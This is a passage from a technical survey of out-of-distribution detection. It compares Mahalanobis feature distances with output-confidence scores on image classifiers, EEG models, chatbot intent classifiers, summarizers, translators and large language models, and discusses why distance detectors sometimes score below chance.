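Feature distances and output confidence perform more similarly on smaller networks. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, maximum logit averaged 79.9% and the plain Mahalanobis distance 79.5%, which makes both weak detectors. On the five pretrained networks that Müller and Hein fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the plain distance was better on all five, by 0.4 to 12 points.

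### Different networks and training methods

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) examined whether the best score varies systematically with the network and the outliers. They compared 22 scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and on a fine-tuned vision transformer. The training sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 broader ones, and TinyImageNet. They trained VGG-13 with three losses and ran every configuration with five random seeds.

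They measured how far each outlier set lies from the training images in CLIP's feature space, then clustered the results into near, middle and far groups rather than sorting the sets by judgment. Their performance metrics track how many mistakes a system makes as it accepts a growing share of inputs. For each setting, they used rank tests to find the scores that were statistically indistinguishable from the best one.

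| Task | Leading scores, VGG-13 | Leading scores, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Own errors on familiar images | softmax confidence, GEN | softmax confidence, GEN |
| Near outliers | energy, maximum logit, often NNGuide | no consistent leader |
| Middle outliers | CTM, fDBD, energy | kernel reconstruction error |
| Far outliers | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, ViM, residual |

CTM compares an input's features with a typical direction for each class, and fDBD measures how far the features are from the classifier's decision boundaries. Reconstruction error is much like ViM's residual, and its kernel version lets the main directions of the training features curve. pNML is computed from the output.

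On VGG-13, output-based scores did best on near outliers, and scores that use the geometry of the features became competitive as the outliers grew more distant. The transformer did not show this pattern. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier connect the difference to neural collapse. VGG-13's class means lined up closely with the final layer's weights, while the transformer's did not, so the transformer's output may leave out more of the information in its features. This link is a correlation, and they did not test it by varying the degree of collapse.

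The Mahalanobis distance seldom reached the leading group on these small datasets, even with normalized features. Normalization improved it in 93% of the comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the transformer, but usually not by enough to reach that group. In an additional test on ImageNet networks, the normalized distance was the best score in 34% of comparisons, more than any other score, while the plain distance was best in 6%. This agrees with Müller and Hein's results and suggests that their ranking holds for large ImageNet classifiers rather than for classifiers in general.

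They also tried to choose detectors without any outliers. They trained a simple model on VGG-13 networks to predict which scores would be competitive from eight measurements of neural collapse, then applied it to ResNet-18. It recommended about eight of the 22 scores for each network. The best recommended score had 55% to 80% less error above the best possible result than CTM had. However, picking the best score from the list requires knowing the outliers, and a random list of the same length also beat CTM. The predicted lists were better than random ones on ResNet-18, but about equal to them on ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers.

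### Outliers and the classifier's own mistakes

Softmax confidence was best on both networks at finding misclassified images from the training distribution. This differs from rejecting outliers. A blurry photograph that could be a cat or a dog belongs to the training distribution, but a careful system might still leave it unclassified.

The earlier two-dimensional example shows why a distance is poorly suited to this. At the origin, midway between the two classes, both classes are equally likely and softmax confidence is at its minimum, yet the plain Mahalanobis detector accepts the input.

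Output confidence has the opposite weakness, because it treats ambiguous images of familiar classes as outliers. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) looked at ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes. Output-based scores barely separated these from images of new classes, with an AUROC of about 60%.

In practice a system needs protection against both problems. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) measured what each kind of score contributes. Their network labels recordings of brain activity (EEG) as normal or abnormal. They created outliers by resampling the test recordings to twice the expected rate, which makes the network's input smoother. Their outlier detector, SITN, uses a separate generative model to convert a recording into noise and checks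 whether that noise looks Gaussian, rather than measuring a feature distance.

| Inputs rejected | Familiar only: share accepted | Familiar only: accuracy | With outliers: share accepted | With outliers: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 80.5% | 100.0% | 67.5% |
| By softmax confidence | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| By SITN | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| By either | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

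Softmax confidence mainly improved accuracy on familiar recordings, while SITN mainly protected against resampled ones. Rejecting any input that failed either test worked best in both conditions. A feature distance could replace SITN only if it detected the relevant outliers, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of just 65.4% on these resampled recordings.

Standard outlier benchmarks give a detector no credit for finding the classifier's errors. If the detector rejects an in-distribution image that the classifier would have misclassified, the rejection counts as a false alarm.

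### Requests to a chatbot

In language, the first clear success for the Mahalanobis distance was in classifying chatbot requests by intent. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa on three collections of requests and used requests that matched none of the training intents as outliers. They also trained a small convolutional network on fixed word vectors. They averaged their results over ten runs.

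| Network | Requests | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, Mahalanobis | FPR95, softmax | FPR95, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | CLINC150 | 97.1% | 98.4% | 12.5% | 7.3% |
| RoBERTa | ROSTD | 99.3% | 99.8% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| RoBERTa | SNIPS | 95.3% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 11.2% |
| Convolutional | CLINC150 | 94.1% | 95.2% | 24.4% | 27.8% |
| Convolutional | ROSTD | 95.2% | 98.1% | 32.5% | 7.8% |
| Convolutional | SNIPS | 93.7% | 87.1% | 20.2% | 37.8% |

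With RoBERTa, feature distance reduced FPR95 by around 40% on all three datasets. With the convolutional network, it performed clearly better than output confidence on one dataset and clearly worse on another. SNIPS has only seven intents, and its results depended heavily on which of them served as outliers.

The feature geometry fits this difference. The CLINC150 class means were 90° apart on average in the fine-tuned RoBERTa, but only about 70° apart in the convolutional network. RoBERTa's outliers also stood out mainly in the components after the first 150, the number of classes. These are low-variance directions, like those in which SVHN images stood out in the CIFAR-10 network.

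Most of the remaining errors were on requests close in meaning to a known intent. CLINC150 has an intent for sending a text message, and the detector wrongly accepted requests to read one. Some other apparent errors were labeling mistakes, such as an ordinary weather question marked as an outlier.

These results depend on having enough training data. Talur and colleagues showed that with five examples per intent, the distance works only after shrinkage stabilizes the covariance estimate.

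### Summaries and translations

A network that writes text has no fixed list of classes, so its usual measure of confidence is perplexity, which is low when the network gave a high probability to each word it wrote. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) tested perplexity on a network fine-tuned to summarize BBC news articles. When given CNN articles, the network often produced "All images are copyrighted" as the summary.

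To compute a distance, they averaged the features of all the words in the network's summary and fitted one Gaussian to the averages for the training summaries. Summaries have no classes, so the relative distance needs a different background. For this, they fitted a second Gaussian to the summaries that the network produced for general web pages. Subtracting the second distance from the first shows whether a summary is closer to the BBC summaries or to the general ones.

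| Outliers (AUROC) | Perplexity | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 42.4% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| Articles from 38 news publishers | 66.5% | 93.3% | 96.2% |
| Stories from Reddit | 90.9% | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Chat dialogues | 85.1% | 98.5% | 99.8% |

Perplexity did worse than chance on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, because the network was more confident about them than about BBC articles.

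The same approach worked on most outliers for an English–French translator. On texts about information technology, the relative distance computed on the input sentences had an AUROC of 95.9%, compared with 34.3% for perplexity. On legal texts, both were below 40%. Legal texts shared more vocabulary with the training data than any other test set. The translator translated them well, so accepting them was arguably right, even though it counts as a failure on the benchmark.

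Ren and colleagues had people rate 100 summaries from each of four sources, then measured how well each score predicted the ratings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On BBC articles, the correlation was 0.256 for perplexity and 0.053 for the relative distance. Over all four sources, the distance did better than perplexity, at 0.385 against 0.300, and adding the two scores' percentile ranks gave 0.415. So perplexity is better for telling good summaries from bad ones within familiar material, while the distance is better for identifying material that the network summarizes badly as a whole. In translation, perplexity did better than the distance even over all sources, at 0.286 against 0.195, but the combination again did best, at 0.361.

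### False statements from large language models

A chatbot can give a false answer to a familiar question. A common misconception may be phrased like thousands of sentences in the training data, and its features may be ordinary. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) therefore treats Mahalanobis distances in language models as signs of familiarity, not of confidence in the answer.

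Early results were poor. According to Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, distances computed on the averaged features of a whole answer did much worse than trivial baselines at picking out bad answers. Their alternative works on tokens, the words and word pieces that a model writes one at a time:

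1. Collect answers whose quality is known, and at each layer fit a Gaussian to the features of the tokens in the good ones.
2. For a new answer, compute every token's Mahalanobis distance at each layer and average over the tokens. This gives one number per layer.
3. Reduce these numbers to ten components, add the probability that the model gave to its answer, and use a linear regression to predict the answer's quality.

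The method's reported improvements over existing methods are substantial on eleven datasets of summaries and questions, with models of 8 and 9 billion parameters. But it is not an outlier detector in the usual sense, because it learns from both good and bad graded answers, and its regression can give a layer's distance a positive or negative weight. Its success shows that the distances contain information about answer quality, but does not show that a large distance indicates a false statement.

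Internal features that detect errors well on their own can add little to a good output-based score, evidently because they repeat much of what the output already reveals. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) combined all the information available from the output into one strong baseline, then added the hidden states. AUROC rose by about 0.4 points for open-ended answers and 3.9 points for multiple-choice questions. They tested hidden states in general rather than distances.

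### Outliers that look more familiar than familiar inputs

Distance detectors have had AUROCs below 50% on both text and EEG, even with features that do contain useful information.

Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, fitted a Mahalanobis distance to nine features of ordinary texts and tested whether it flagged toxic, hateful or ironic ones. The features summarized how a small language model's internal activations changed from layer to layer. Saghir compared texts of similar length, because a score can seem to detect unusual texts when it is only picking up differences in length. One competing score's AUROC on spam messages fell from 91.9% to 53.0% after this correction.

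| Outliers | Distance (AUROC) | Linear classifier on the same features (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic chat messages | 45.7% | 65.6% |
| Hateful tweets | 44.4% | 64.4% |
| Ironic tweets | 43.5% | 61.4% |

The classifier learned from labeled outliers, an advantage no detector would have. Still, its results show that the features differ between the groups.

The explanation is that a distance depends on spread as well as position. If the outliers have mean $\nu$ and covariance $C$, and the familiar texts have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the average squared distance of the outliers is

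$$(\nu - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\nu - \mu) + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-1} C)$$

For familiar texts, the first term (the mean shift) is zero and the second (the spread) equals the number of features, here nine. Suppose the outliers' mean is one whitened unit away, but their variance is only 70% as large in every direction. Their average is then 1 + 6.3 = 7.3, less than the familiar texts' 9. The hateful and toxic texts likewise had means farther from the reference but varied less. When Saghir gave them the same overall spread as the familiar texts, AUROC rose to 54.5% and 57.2%. The same adjustment lowered AUROC from 74.2% to 63.6% on spam, where the outliers had been more spread out.

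The reversals are small, and the toxic-chat result is within the margin of error. Ten earlier tests showed no other significant reversal. But the formula applies to any Mahalanobis detector, and the EEG results include a much larger reversal that may have a similar cause.

Bomatter and Gouk altered recordings from two hospital collections, TUAB and CAUEEG, in ways that different equipment or software settings can cause. The table compares the Mahalanobis distance with energy on the same classifiers.

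| Change to the recording (AUROC) | TUAB, energy | TUAB, Mahalanobis | CAUEEG, energy | CAUEEG, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different reference electrode (Cz) | 43.5% | 85.1% | 23.0% | 92.5% |
| All channels shuffled | 39.1% | 77.5% | 48.3% | 79.9% |
| Resampled to 200 Hz | 45.1% | 65.4% | 53.1% | 64.0% |
| Frequencies above 15 Hz weakened | 53.6% | 54.1% | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| Frequencies below 2 Hz weakened | 55.8% | 34.8% | 64.0% | 26.3% |
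| Frequencies below 8 Hz weakened | 68.4% | 28.5% | 79.2% | 15.3% |

The distance was the best or nearly the best of the scores computed from the classifier on the first three changes. On high-pass-filtered recordings, which have lost their slow waves, it did worse than chance, and stronger filters made it worse.

A plausible but untested explanation is that slow waves make up much of an EEG signal's strength, so removing them weakens the network's activations and leaves the features shorter or less varied, as happened with plain black and gray images in some vision networks. If so, normalizing feature length might help. Reversing the score would not solve the problem, because it would raise the result for the strongest filter from 15.3% to 84.7% but lower the result for the changed electrode from 92.5% to 7.5%, and nobody knows in advance which change will occur.

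SITN did not have this problem, with AUROCs of 87.2% and 89.9% for the strongest high-pass filter and above 99% for the changed electrode. But it requires training a separate generative model, while the Mahalanobis distance reuses the classifier.

These were all accidental changes. People who deliberately manipulate an input can also defeat scores of this kind.

### Are these methods answering the wrong question?

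Li and colleagues argue that a better formula could not repair such failures. A feature distance measures whether an input produces unusual features, but the user wants to know whether the input comes from a different source. A familiar source can produce a rare input, and an unfamiliar source can produce inputs with ordinary features.

Their simplest demonstration uses a ResNet-18 trained on only three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), which it classified with 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, because nothing in training required it to tell the two apart. With dogs as outliers, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%.

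They then divided the detector's errors on ImageNet classifiers into two main parts. To estimate how many outliers have features that no detector could separate from those of familiar images, they trained a linear classifier on features from both and called its remaining error irreducible. To estimate the harm from irrelevant directions, they kept only the principal components that worked best for a given outlier set. This raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but components chosen for one outlier set made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing the outliers.

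The second finding agrees with the earlier results on defect images. The first is less well supported, because a linear classifier does not give an upper limit on how well the features can separate outliers from familiar inputs. If familiar inputs lie near 0 in some direction and outliers lie near −10 and 10, no linear score can separate them, but squared distance from 0 separates them perfectly. Some of the error that Li and colleagues call irreducible may therefore be reducible.

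Their most general argument comes from Bayes' rule. The probability that an input $x$ is an outlier increases with the ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

and a detector fitted only to familiar data estimates just the denominator. A better estimate of $p_{\text{in}}$ can even make detection worse. Suppose familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and outliers follow one with mean 2 and the same variance. Scoring inputs by their squared distance from the true mean gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Moving the assumed mean far to the left makes it a terrible model of the familiar data, but raises AUROC to 92.1%, because the score then simply increases with $x$.

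The best reply comes from the same example. If the outliers had a mean of −2 instead, the shifted model's AUROC would be 7.9%, while the correct model's would still be 85.5%. A user has reason to choose the shifted model only if they already know where the outliers will be. Without that knowledge, $p_{\text{out}}$ is unspecified, and the question that Li and colleagues call the right one has no definite answer. Every detector relies on some assumption about the outliers. Ranking by density alone amounts to assuming that they are spread evenly, and using the relative Mahalanobis distance amounts to assuming that they resemble the training classes as a whole.

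Training a network on examples of outliers doesn't necessarily avoid this problem. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "outlier". It recognized bottles and cans as outliers, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like the two familiar classes. The approach works when the outlier examples are broad enough. In the summarization tests, a classifier trained to distinguish BBC summaries from summaries of general web pages detected the CNN and Daily Mail articles with an AUROC of 98.9%, compared with 95.8% for the relative distance.

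The reply doesn't help a detector whose features omit the relevant difference, but it does suggest that the dog example is better evidence about a network trained on three classes than about distances. Li and colleagues themselves accept that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection, and Barkley and colleagues' results with frozen DINOv3 features support this. But scale has not removed the difficulty. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, the linear classifier trained on the outliers fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, a set of new classes similar to those in ImageNet, and the best actual detector did worse.
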